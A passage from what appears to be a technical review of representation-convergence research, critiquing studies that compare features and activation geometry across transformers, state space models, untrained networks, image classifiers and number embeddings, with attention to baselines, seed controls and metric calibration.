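Whether 0.35 is above chance depends on how often the latents fire. Two independent latents that each fire on 0.4% of tokens would have an expected score of about 0.002, so 0.35 would be strong evidence of a relationship. But if one latent fires on every token, its score with any other latent equals the other latent's firing rate. If most Mamba latents fired on 35 to 41% of tokens, a single always-active Pythia latent would be enough to produce nearly the whole published distribution. An SAE whose latents fire this often would be a poor one, but Nagaraj and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing and give no firing rates, so this explanation remains possible.

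The study acknowledges that it has no null distribution and suggests random pairs of latents as a future baseline. Random pairs would be too lenient because the search keeps the best of 32,768 candidates. A better baseline would pair Mamba's activations on one text with Pythia's activations on another, then repeat the whole search. This preserves every firing rate and removes only the link between the two networks' inputs. The study also has no seed control for either the SAEs or the models.

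Nagaraj and colleagues interpret the few exceptions as a sign that Mamba's fixed-size state forces unrelated patterns into one latent. Their main example is a Mamba latent that responds to times in tables, slashes in web addresses and hyphens in school grades, while its Pythia partner responds only to the line break after a time. They present this as a hypothesis, partly because the Mamba SAE has far fewer latents and may have merged the patterns for that reason. Training a second SAE on the same Mamba model, with as many latents as the Pythia SAE, would be a simple way to check whether the mixture comes from the network or from the SAE.

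## Geometry of transformers and state space models, with untrained networks as a baseline

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared how networks arrange their activations as a whole, which matching latents one by one doesn't show. They studied two transformer families, Pythia and Falcon, and two state space families, Mamba and FalconMamba. The main comparisons pair models of the same size and tokenizer, Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B and Falcon-7B with FalconMamba-7B. The paper also covers Jamba2, a hybrid that alternates transformer and state space blocks. The comparisons use no SAEs, so SAE seeds can't affect the results, but the scores don't identify individual features.

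### One dominant direction or many

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz ran about 500,000 tokens of educational web text through each model and measured the residual stream at every layer in three ways. The first is the effective rank, which Gerasimov and colleagues used for decoder vectors. The second is the share of variance along the first principal component, the single direction in which the activations vary most. The third is IsoScore, which is 1 if the activations vary equally in every direction (isotropically) and falls as the variance concentrates in a few directions.

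These measures can give different impressions of the same activations. If activations vary equally in 100 perpendicular directions, the effective rank is 100. If one direction's singular value is ten times each of the others, that direction holds half of the variance, but the effective rank falls only to about 88.

The state space models had higher effective ranks than transformers of the same size in all but the final layers. Regardless of model size, the first principal component accounted for far more of the variance in the transformers, and their IsoScore was much lower.

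Jamba2 is the best evidence that the architecture causes this difference, because both kinds of layer belong to one network with one training corpus. After each attention layer, the effective rank dropped and the first component's share rose. The Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. (The paper's text also has IsoScore rising at the attention layers, which contradicts its own definition and is probably a slip.)

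In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in different data. They averaged each model's activations over the tokens of short texts. In the middle layers of four transformers, two directions accounted for 98 to 99.8% of the variance, compared with 10 to 20% in Mamba.

A few tokens may account for part of the contrast. Gabriel and colleagues found that in three of the four transformers, the first token of every text had the largest activation. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's texts averaged about 330 tokens. In a text of that length, if the first token's activation were 50 times as long as each of the others, it would make up 88% of the total squared length. Repeating the measurements without first tokens would show how much the two designs differ on the remaining tokens.

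### Agreement on concepts and neighbours

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz then tested whether the different shapes affect how much information the activations hold. They trained small networks to compress each activation vector to $r$ numbers and reconstruct it. They then replaced one token's activation vector with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Across layers, the changes in Pythia and Mamba had a correlation of 0.86 for $r=64$ and 0.91 for $r=512$.

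Correlation ignores differences in level. A stricter coefficient that includes them gave 0.64 and 0.83. The two models therefore lose information at similar depths, but they lose noticeably different amounts under a tight bottleneck. These figures exclude Mamba's final layer, which was much more sensitive than Pythia's.

For concepts, they used LAMA, a dataset that pairs facts of 41 types, such as occupations and capitals, with sentences from Wikipedia. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to identify the object of each fact from the activations, and limited each probe to $r$ dimensions. Pythia and Mamba needed about the same number of dimensions for the same accuracy. Removing the principal components with the most variance also lowered accuracy about equally for both models, so the transformer's dominant direction doesn't seem to hold more of this information.

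The probe's task is easy, however, because its input is the activation at the object's own last token. For a sentence that ends in "sitcom", the probe predicts "sitcom" from the activation at that word. It could do this well even if the network only passed each token's identity along its residual stream. The result is better evidence that both architectures store the current word in similarly small subspaces than that they store facts in similar ways.

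Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also compared the networks with CKA. High-variance directions dominate this score, so the researchers first whitened the activations, rescaling them so that activations on general text vary equally in all directions. Pythia's and Mamba's activations were then much more similar on examples of a single type of fact than on general text. Similarity was also higher for facts without whitening, with average scores of 0.78 for facts and 0.52 for general text.

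Sample size may explain some of this. The general-text score used about 10,000 tokens, and the score for a single type of fact probably used far fewer examples. At these models' width of 2,048, unstructured activations would have a CKA of about 0.17 with 10,000 inputs and 0.67 with 1,000. Using the same number of examples for both scores would remove this effect.

The last comparison, m-KNN, avoids the problem because its chance level is only 0.001 for 10,000 tokens with ten neighbours each. Pythia and Mamba had high overlap at corresponding depths, and so did Falcon-7B and FalconMamba-7B. But the models in each pair share a tokenizer, so some of the overlap may come from matching identical tokens. For example, the nearest neighbours of a comma may mostly be other commas. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz plotted untrained networks alongside the trained ones, which is the right comparison, but they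 don't give the untrained networks' values in the text.

They also tracked Pythia during training. At step 5,000, about 4% of the way through, Pythia's neighbourhoods already matched Mamba's as closely as they matched those of the final Pythia model. IsoScore and the first component's share of variance settled only after about 25% of training, and the effective rank rose and then fell.

Early agreement suggests the shared neighbourhoods depend on simple regularities, which a network can learn quickly. But 4% of Pythia's training is more than 10 billion tokens, so the result doesn't mean that networks agree without learning. Kapoor and colleagues also found that image networks from different seeds reached most of their agreement early.

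The missing control is a second Pythia model of the same size, trained with a different random seed. PolyPythias includes such models up to 410 million parameters, so the experiment would be possible with Mamba-370m.

### Mamba against four transformers

Gabriel and colleagues compared Mamba-1.4B, a state space model, with four transformers of similar size: Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B. Despite its title, the study therefore covers two basic designs. The researchers wrote two sets of 200 short texts, the second as an independent replication. Within each set, they measured how often two models had the same nearest neighbor for a text. They left out code and non-English text, which every model places far from everything else. With the remaining 160 texts in each set, two models would agree by chance at a rate of 1/159, or 0.0063.

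| Nearest-neighbour match, final layer | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Six pairs of transformers | 0.388 | 0.474 |
| Four pairs with Mamba | 0.230 | 0.306 |
| All ten pairs | 0.324 | 0.407 |
| All ten pairs, as a multiple of chance | 50 | 65 |

Even the weakest pair, Mamba and OLMo, matched 35 to 43 times as often as chance. The gap between the two groups was also much smaller at 75% of each network's depth (0.014 on the first set and 0.004 on the second) than at the final layer (0.16 and 0.17).

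Most of the change in the last layer comes from the transformers. Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo sharply rearrange their activations there, partly in the same way, while Mamba's activations change little. Gabriel and colleagues describe this pattern but don't claim to know its cause. The final-layer gap may therefore reflect how the networks prepare their output more than which features they have learned.

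Every pair that included Mamba scored lower than every pair of transformers, even Mamba and Pythia, which were both trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer. Only one state space model was tested, so the lower scores could come from the architecture or from something particular to Mamba. Averaging over tokens may also have lowered Mamba's scores, because its last-token activations separated the categories of text better than its averaged activations did.

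The ranking of model pairs changed when Gabriel and colleagues allowed a linear map between the models. They fitted each map on some of the texts, then tested whether it could match the activations for a new text in one model to those for the same text in another. Mamba was no longer in the weakest pairs, and the most accurate of the 20 maps, at 0.97, was between Mamba and SmolLM2. Much of the difference in nearest neighbours may therefore come from uneven stretching of the activations, which a linear map can undo.

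The multiples of chance are large partly because chance is so low, and beating a shuffled baseline doesn't require shared learning. For example, in one of Gabriel and colleagues' early results, the models agreed on which categories of text were similar, with a correlation of 0.914. The correlation fell to 0.808 without code and non-English text, and shuffling the category labels still gave 0.627 on average. Even random groups of texts differ in word length and rarity, and all the models respond to these differences. Gabriel and colleagues did not build on this result.

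They also rank-correlated the distances between texts in two models. On the two sets, the correlation was 0.90 and 0.93 at the embedding layer, before the networks had processed anything, and 0.64 and 0.65 at the final layer. They attribute the higher correlations to shared words.

### What an untrained network can show

An untrained network preserves the similarity between inputs that share words, so it is a stricter baseline than shuffling. Experimenters give the same architecture new random weights, run the same inputs through it and compute the same score. If two untrained networks score as high as two trained ones, the score alone is not evidence of learned convergence.

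Untrained networks can be similar because random weights largely preserve the arrangement of the inputs. In the simplest case, the inputs vary equally in $p$ independent directions, and two linear layers of width $d$ have separate random weights. With many inputs, their CKA is approximately

$$\frac{d}{p+d}.$$

For $p=100$ and $d=2{,}048$, that is 0.95, although the layers share no weights and are untrained. Both layers keep nearby inputs close together. In language models, texts that share many words start close together.

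This may help explain the CKA of 0.864 that *Convergence Without Understanding* reports for untrained language models, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The study used 14 models and 800 problems from four benchmarks. Neighbourhood overlap, measured with five neighbours per problem, was also higher in the untrained models (0.592 compared with 0.435). The study concludes that training makes the networks less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data statistics.

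The second conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers, because trained and untrained networks may agree on different neighbours. Two untrained networks might place a pair of problems together because both problems mention apples, while two trained networks might place another pair together because both require division. In that case, none of the trained networks' overlap would have been present before training. Scoring a trained network against an untrained one would help to show whether any of it was. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) made both comparisons for image networks, and found that untrained networks shared dimensions with each other far above chance (a score of 0.223).

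The comparison also depends on which layers are compared. The study divided each network at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The trained models had a CKA of 0.875 before this point, slightly above the untrained average, and 0.274 after it.

By contrast, *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained encoders were 30 to 100 times as aligned as untrained ones on two measures. One was CKA, which can't exceed 1, so the untrained networks' CKA must have been about 0.03 or lower. An untrained baseline therefore has to come from the same models, inputs and scoring procedure as the result it checks.

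The scoring method can reverse the ranking of trained and untrained networks. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) examined an untrained network that had appeared to match activity in the first area of human visual cortex better than a trained one. This advantage depended on the normalisation convention. Under one convention, the overall strength of the response to each image dominated the comparison, especially in the untrained network.

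Untrained networks are an equally useful check on SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) reports that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also produce latents with plausible explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same with a random GPT-2. Such latents may simply respond to particular tokens, whose identity the residual stream preserves even without training.

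### Correcting for width and for the choice of layers

The higher CKA of untrained networks may also be partly due to the dimensions of their activations. With 800 inputs, unrelated activations that vary equally in all directions would have a CKA of about 0.72 at width 2,048 and 0.84 at width 4,096. The untrained models' 0.864 is not far above that. If training concentrates the activations in fewer directions, as it seems to in transformers, it lowers the chance level and can lower the raw score too. The difference between 0.864 and 0.612 is therefore not enough to establish that training reduced the real similarity.

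Gröger and colleagues designed their shuffling correction for such cases. When a study reports the best match between any two layers, $T_{\text{obs}}$, they apply each shuffle to all the layers of one network at once and again keep only the highest score. A few hundred shuffles give a threshold $c$ that unrelated networks would exceed at most 5% of the time, and the calibrated score is

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

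With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and a perfect score stays at 1. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum would still favour deeper networks.

Width inflates CKA even when two networks are related. Gröger and colleagues show that if the true value is 0.25, the measured value can approach 1 as the networks get wider while the number of inputs stays the same.

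Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration to 204 pairs of a language model and an image network, using 1,024 images with matching text. Supporters of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis had pointed out that such pairs become more similar as the language model becomes more capable. The table gives the correlation between the language models' capability and each similarity score. They computed the Procrustes score on a smaller set of pairs because it takes a lot of computation.

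| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| m-KNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| m-KNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, only neighbourhood overlap keeps its full trend, but the correlation for linear CKA is still 0.45, well above zero. All 204 pairs remained above chance on both kinds of measure. The calibration casts doubt on whether overall geometry becomes more similar with capability, but not on whether the networks have anything in common.

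Shi and colleagues object that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself weaken or reverse a trend. This objection applies to the CKA rows but is no reason to doubt the neighbourhood result. Neighbourhood overlap is therefore the safer measure for comparing transformers with state space models, especially since the two designs spread their variance so differently.

Even neighbourhood measures need an untrained baseline as well as calibration, because untrained networks would easily pass a shuffle test. With 800 inputs and five neighbours, chance overlap is 0.006, so the untrained models' overlap of 0.592 is about 95 times chance. Gabriel and colleagues found a lower multiple for their trained models, though they used different texts and models.

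Gröger and colleagues gave the same artificial inputs to two unrelated random networks and found that the raw CKA rose with width but the calibrated CKA stayed at zero. By the formula $d/(p+d)$, a result near zero should require inputs that vary in many more directions than the networks have outputs. Texts with many words in common are a very different kind of input, so the result probably doesn't apply to language models.

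### Shared relations and shared distances

m-KNN differs from CKA in two ways. It considers only nearby inputs, and it ignores how far apart they are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the second difference matters more. They repeated Gröger and colleagues' comparison with a new measure that was meant to be global but to ignore distances.

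The measure uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. For 1,024 inputs, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. After calibration, this score also increased with model capability. Across the 204 pairs, it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with m-KNN.

However, much of a minimum spanning tree reflects local structure. It always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, provided no two distances are equal. Each link can connect at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so with 1,024 inputs, at least 512 of the 1,023 links are between nearest neighbours. The high correlation with m-KNN therefore comes partly from how the tree is constructed. Scoring only the remaining links would be a better test of whether the networks agree beyond local neighbourhoods.

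To add distances gradually, You and colleagues gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\left|\ln D_A-\ln D_B\right|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling. A smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for $\tau=1$, 0.39 for $\tau=0.1$ and almost zero for $\tau=0.01$. The table shows how much of the original calibrated score remained on average.

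| Strictness | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau=1$ | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $\tau=0.1$ | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $\tau=0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs they relate to each other, but much less on the distances between those inputs. The first two rows are roughly what one would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10 to 20%, which many researchers would call fairly good agreement. The drop to about 6% mainly shows that few lengths agree to within a percent or two. The stronger evidence for their conclusion is that the increase with capability also flattened as the distance requirement became stricter.

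## Image networks with architecture, objective and data varied one at a time

The comparisons of transformers with state space models had only one or two networks of each design, but researchers who study image networks have far more to choose from. For *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (May 2026), Florian Mahner, Johannes Roth and colleagues collected 162 published networks and picked out groups that differ mainly in architecture, in training objective (what the network learns to do) or in training images.

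They conclude that none of these factors explains why some features recur across networks. Their results support this for architecture, which had little detectable effect on how widely features recur, but not for the training task, which had a large effect. Most of the data comparisons used similar training sets, so they are a limited test of whether data matters.

### Fifty dimensions per network

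The researchers showed every network the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in the layer just before the output. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are a network's activation vectors for two photographs, their similarity is

$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The researchers then looked for a table $W$ with one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries that minimises

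$$\tfrac12\lVert S-WW^\top\rVert_F^2 .$$

Each column of $W$ is a dimension, and its entries are the photographs' loadings. If two photographs of dogs have loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 on a dimension, that dimension adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to their similarity. Since a dimension can only add similarity, it tends to pick out one group of photographs, such as pictures of food.

Because the method starts from distances, it needs no rotation between networks and works for networks of any width.

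To compare two networks, the researchers matched their dimensions one to one and took the squared cosine of each pair. The dimensions have no negative values, so even unrelated ones have a positive cosine. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the photographs 1,000 times, used the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold, and rescaled the real scores as Gröger and colleagues do for CKA. A dimension's universality is its average score with the other 161 networks.

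Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54 and averaged 0.196. Two factorizations of the same network from different random starts had a median agreement of only 0.84, which is the ceiling for universality. The most universal dimension reached 64% of this ceiling, and the average dimension reached 23%.

The ceiling is equivalent to a seed control for the SAE alone, and the researchers acknowledge that retraining the network too would probably lower it. If two training runs of the same network scored only 0.6 against each other, a score of 0.54 between different networks would be close to the best possible.

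Fifty dimensions also give a much coarser description than an SAE with tens of thousands of latents. They capture broad groupings of photographs, and the method can't recover features that a network stores in superposition.

### A larger effect of task than of architecture

The table shows five of the comparisons. Omega squared ($\omega^2$) estimates how much of the variation between networks the grouping explains, and Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The p-values are corrected for five comparisons.

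| What differs | Networks | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers | $\omega^2=0.07$ | 0.33 |
| Visual task | 23 ResNet-50 encoders | $\omega^2=0.60$ | below 0.001 |
| Type of self-supervised training | 10 ResNet-50 networks | $g=1.76$ | 0.065 |
| Use of captions | 9 vision transformers | $\omega^2=0.38$ | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K | 12 networks in matched families | $g=-0.18$ | above 0.99 |

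The 64 classifiers were 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, 6 MLP-Mixers (which combine image patches without convolution or attention) and 3 hybrids. All learned the same task on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. Architecture explained about 7% of the variation in their average universality, but the confidence interval extends to 29%, so a moderate effect is possible. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.07.

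The visual tasks come from Taskonomy, which trained networks of the same design on the same images for different tasks, such as removing noise, estimating depth or classifying objects. The researchers analysed 25 of these encoders but left two out of the statistical test because each was the only member of its group. Encoders for classifying objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those for 3D, geometric and 2D tasks. The gap between the highest encoder (object classification) and the lowest (denoising) was 0.125, which is large compared with the overall average of 0.196.

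All four groups had low averages, between 0.05 and 0.12. The researchers attribute this to the narrowness of the tasks, but that explains object classification poorly, because many of the other networks also learned it. The images may be the reason, since Taskonomy's photographs show building interiors. Comparing Taskonomy's object classifier with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet would test this, because the two have the same architecture and similar tasks.

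The two smaller comparisons also suggest that the objective matters. Among networks that learned without labels, those with contrastive objectives scored higher than those that learned tasks such as recognising rotations or solving jigsaws. Contrastive objectives reward similar activations for altered copies of the same photograph. Among the nine vision transformers, the ones that learned only to match images with captions scored lowest. Neither difference was significant after correction, but with nine or ten networks, only a very large effect could have reached significance.

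A separate experiment measured universality in nine networks before and after further training to match human similarity judgments. Universality rose in eight of them, and the average increased from 0.203 to 0.258. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is further evidence that changing the objective can change how widely a network's features recur.

### Training sets that overlap

Networks trained on ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K had almost the same universality, which suggests that adding many more categories makes little difference. But ImageNet-1K's classes come from ImageNet-21K, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of training on unrelated images.

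The researchers also compared seven CLIP networks, which learn to match images with captions. These networks share an architecture and objective but learned from different web collections. Their universality varied less than that of seven networks drawn at random from the 162 (p = 0.009). But the random networks also differ in architecture and objective, so they would probably vary more even if the training data had a considerable effect. Seven CLIP networks trained on one collection from different seeds would be a better reference. Most of the seven collections also draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

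A revision of the study adds four networks with more distinct training data. They share a modified AlexNet architecture and a self-supervised objective.

| Training images | Average universality |
|---|---|
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 0.056 |
| Places (Places-256) | 0.086 |
| Varied objects (OpenImages) | 0.102 |
| Varied objects (ImageNet-1K) | 0.106 |

The network trained on faces scored about half as high as the one trained on ImageNet, although its dataset was more than twice as large. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the choice of training data doesn't substantially change universality. The researchers caution that the datasets differ in size and composition. The test photographs are also a poor match for the face network, which may have many features for telling faces apart that pictures of objects never activate.

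Even the ImageNet version was well below the overall average of 0.196. It was trained on the same images as many other networks in the collection, so much of the gap must come from its architecture, objective or training settings.

### Food, plants and round objects

To find out what the dimensions represent, human raters judged whether the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 representative dimensions shared a concept, a visual property, both or neither. Among the least universal dimensions, 78% had no recognisable theme, compared with 4% of the most universal. Among the most universal, 80% involved a concept, with or without a visual property. The share of purely visual dimensions was about the same at every level of universality.

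A dimension for prepared food had a universality of 0.30, one for green plants 0.29, and one for round objects, such as dials and wheels, 0.15. Another, at 0.01, grouped animals, tools, food and people for no apparent reason.

A second measure, which doesn't depend on human raters, splits the variation in a dimension's loadings into differences between kinds of object and differences among the 12 photographs of each kind. For the most universal tenth of dimensions, 78% of the variation was between kinds, compared with 29% for the least universal tenth. Random loadings would give about 8%, so even dimensions specific to one network carry some information about what an object is.

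Removing a model-specific dimension also worsened the reconstruction of the similarities about as much as removing a universal one did. Features that networks don't share are therefore a substantial part of how each network organises the photographs.

The emphasis on concepts is partly due to the choice of layer, because a classifier has to separate categories just before its output. When the researchers repeated the analysis a tenth of the way through the networks, raters labelled only 3% of dimensions as purely conceptual and 14% as both conceptual and visual. Universal dimensions were easier to interpret at every depth, but the correlation between universality and conceptual content rose from 0.26 in early layers to 0.61 in the penultimate layer.

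### Equal averages can hide different features

The architecture comparison tests whether one design's features recur more widely than another's, not whether networks of the same design share more features than networks of different designs. Suppose a collection has ten convolutional networks and ten transformers, and every network scores 0.4 with each of its own kind and 0 with each of the other kind. Both groups would average 0.19, so the test would find no effect of architecture even though the two designs shared no features.

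The real networks are not like this. When the researchers recomputed universality using only networks from other architecture classes, the ranking of networks stayed similar (correlation 0.83). Comparing average scores within and between classes would show more directly how much agreement is lost when the architecture changes.

The scores also depend on which networks are in the collection. Each of the 64 ImageNet classifiers is compared with 161 networks, and 63 of those (39%) are also ImageNet-1K classifiers. A Taskonomy encoder shares its training images with only 24 of the networks it is compared with. A feature that helps with ImageNet will therefore look more universal than an equally reproducible feature for indoor scenes. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, give an extreme example. If every network in a set learned to count red pixels, that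 feature would have a high universality score, though few networks outside the set would have it. Random subsets of the 162 networks gave nearly the same ranking, but they contain roughly the same mixture of training data as the full collection.

The researchers used published networks, so they could not keep the training settings constant. Learning rate, image augmentation and training length may all vary along with the factor under study. Morcos and colleagues found that differences in learning rate alone could divide networks of identical design into clusters.

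Some of the networks also inherit weights from others. For example, the collection contains three networks from the SEER project both before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. This has little effect on the averages, because one closely related network among 161 can add at most 0.006 to a score.

The lack of repeated training runs is more serious. For instance, the 34 convolutional classifiers are different designs with one run each. Differences between runs are part of the variation within each group, so the significance tests partly account for them. But the study has no model seed control to compare with the disagreement between designs.

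### Twenty copies of one network

Chen and Bonner's study does include a seed comparison. Chen and Bonner analysed four sets of networks:

| What differs | Networks | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 20 ResNet-18 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet | 36,596 |
| Architecture | 19 ImageNet classifiers | 149,743 |
| Training task | 9 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet images | 43,132 |
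| Random weights, without training | 20 ResNet-18 networks | 9,413 |

The dimensions are the principal components of each layer, after pooling that removes information about where in the image a feature occurs. A weighted sum of another network's activations predicts each component, and the correlation between the prediction and the component is measured on photographs not used to fit the weights. A component's universality is its median correlation across the other networks in the set. A high score means that other networks contain the same information, even if no single unit represents it. Allowing only one predictor unit gave a similar pattern.

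Even when only the starting weights differed, most dimensions had a universality close to 0 and a small group had one close to 1. The sets with different architectures and tasks showed much the same pattern. A dimension's failure to recur in another architecture is therefore weak evidence that the architecture matters, because most dimensions also fail to recur in a new run of the same network. Wang and colleagues' seed controls for Pythia and Mamba led to a similar conclusion.

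The seed and architecture sets aren't matched closely enough to measure how much changing the architecture reduces agreement. The seed set uses a small network and Tiny ImageNet, while the architecture set uses many designs and full-size ImageNet images. The number of dimensions with universality near 0 also overstates how much the networks differ, because Chen and Bonner give components with hardly any variance the same weight as the largest ones. Universal dimensions tended to be among the larger components.

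The two studies had different results on depth. Chen and Bonner found similar proportions of highly universal dimensions throughout the networks, whereas average universality in the larger collection fell from 0.377 in early layers to 0.196 in the penultimate one. The difference may come from their methods. Chen and Bonner made each prediction from all of the other network's sampled layers, so a feature still counted as shared if the other network computed it earlier or later. The larger study compared only layers at the same relative depth.

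### Untrained networks agree on different things

Chen and Bonner found that untrained networks also share some dimensions almost perfectly, but these represent simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness across the image. To measure conceptual content, they correlated the similarity of two photographs in the 100 most universal dimensions of the penultimate layer with the similarity of their captions. The correlation was 0.05 for untrained networks and 0.37 for networks trained on different tasks. It was 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions of the trained networks.

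In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, untrained versions of 79 architectures agreed with each other slightly more than the trained networks did (0.223 compared with 0.196). But their agreement with the trained networks was only 0.047, compared with 0.030 for random noise and 0.031 for dimensions computed from raw pixels, so training replaces one set of shared dimensions with another.

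Networks can also be compared with animal and human brains, which share neither their weights nor their training images. In the larger study, networks with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the visual cortex of two macaques, with a correlation of 0.74 across networks. Among untrained networks, the correlation was only 0.06.

Chen and Bonner obtained similar results with brain scans of eight people. In their seed set, a dimension's universality correlated at 0.61 with how well the scans predicted it. The correlation fell to 0.29 after they controlled for each component's rank by variance, so much of it came from the size of the components. But when they reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, its similarity to the visual cortex stayed about the same or rose slightly.

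## Number features in transformers, linear recurrent networks and LSTMs

Fu and colleagues trained their own networks instead of comparing published ones, so that they could control the training settings. Their language models have around 300 million parameters and learned from the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. In each experiment they changed the architecture, the optimizer or the text, and tried to keep everything else the same.

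The study covers one kind of feature, the way a network represents whole numbers. The models use the Llama 3 tokenizer, which gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token. A network stores one vector per token, called an embedding, and looks it up before the first layer runs. The embedding of 17 in one network corresponds to the embedding of 17 in every other, so the thousand number embeddings are easy to compare without an SAE or a search for matching features.

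### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that language models add numbers using patterns that repeat at regular intervals as the numbers increase. A pattern with period 10 has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, so it tracks the last digit. A pattern with period 2 separates odd from even numbers.

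The Fourier transform detects such patterns. If $e(n)$ is the embedding of the number $n$ and there are $N$ numbers, the component at frequency $\nu$ is

$$F_\nu=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}e(n)\,e^{-2\pi i\nu n}.$$

Each term in the sum multiplies a number's embedding by a wave that repeats every $1/\nu$ numbers. If the embeddings repeat at the same interval, the terms add up, and otherwise they largely cancel. A spike at period $T$ means the power $\lVert F_{1/T}\rVert^2$ is clearly higher than at neighbouring frequencies.

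Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models that don't rely on standard attention, such as Mamba, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. They also found the spikes in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no network.

Round numbers are probably the reason. If multiples of ten occur twice as often as other numbers, and all other numbers are equally common, the counts have equal power at the frequencies 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10, and none at any other frequency above zero. Writers' preference for round numbers is therefore enough to produce spikes at periods 10, 5 and 2.

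A network could therefore have all three spikes only because its embeddings record how common each number is. Zhou, Fu and colleagues state in *FoNE* that number embeddings mainly reflect frequency in text rather than numerical properties. Separately trained networks that share these spikes have converged, but on something that could be obtained by counting tokens, so token frequency is the right null baseline for this feature.

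### Predicting a number's remainder

For a stricter test, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$ from the embedding $e(n)$. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the accuracy for guessing:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}.$$

Kappa is 0 at chance and 100% for a perfect probe. At $T=10$, a kappa of 85% means the probe predicts the last digit correctly about 87% of the time. The embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labelling of a thousand numbers, so the researchers tested the probe on held-out numbers.

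The paper calls the spikes spectral convergence and a successful probe geometric convergence. The table gives kappa in percent for three networks and the raw counts. Like Mamba, Gated DeltaNet is a linear recurrent network with a fixed-size state.

| System | $T=2$ | $T=5$ | $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 64 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 55 | 78 |
| LSTM | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Token counts, no network | 4 | 4 | 3 |

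All four have the spikes, but only the transformer and Gated DeltaNet arrange the numbers so that a linear probe can find the remainder.

The scores at $T=5$ understate what the embeddings contain. The last digit determines the remainder after division by 5, so merging the answers of the transformer's $T=10$ probe into five classes would give a kappa of about 84. A direct probe for $T=5$ does worse, presumably because it must put digits such as 2 and 7 in the same class even though their embeddings are far apart.

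At $T=4$, the transformer's kappa is 35, which Fu and colleagues call nontrivial. But a probe that detected only whether a number is odd or even, and guessed between the two possible remainders, would get a kappa of 33. The embeddings may contain hardly any information about division by 4 beyond parity. For $T=3$, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, the probes stayed near chance.

Published language models did better, including one smaller than these networks. Fu and colleagues probed eight, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and all had a kappa above 98 at periods 2, 5 and 10. Some also encoded remainders that the last digit doesn't determine. At $T=3$, Mamba-2.8B scored 99, Llama-3.2-3B 74 and GPT-2 about zero. These remainders would be a harder test of convergence, since a preference for round numbers produces no spike at period 3. But the published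 models differ in data, size and tokenizer, so we can't tell from their scores which of these matters.

### How a spike can exist while the classes overlap

Fu and colleagues' Theorem 1 explains how two networks can have similar spikes and very different probe scores. For each remainder $r$, let $C_r$ be the set of numbers with that remainder and $\mu_r$ their average embedding, and let $\mu$ be the average over all numbers. Two tables measure the spread between classes and within them:

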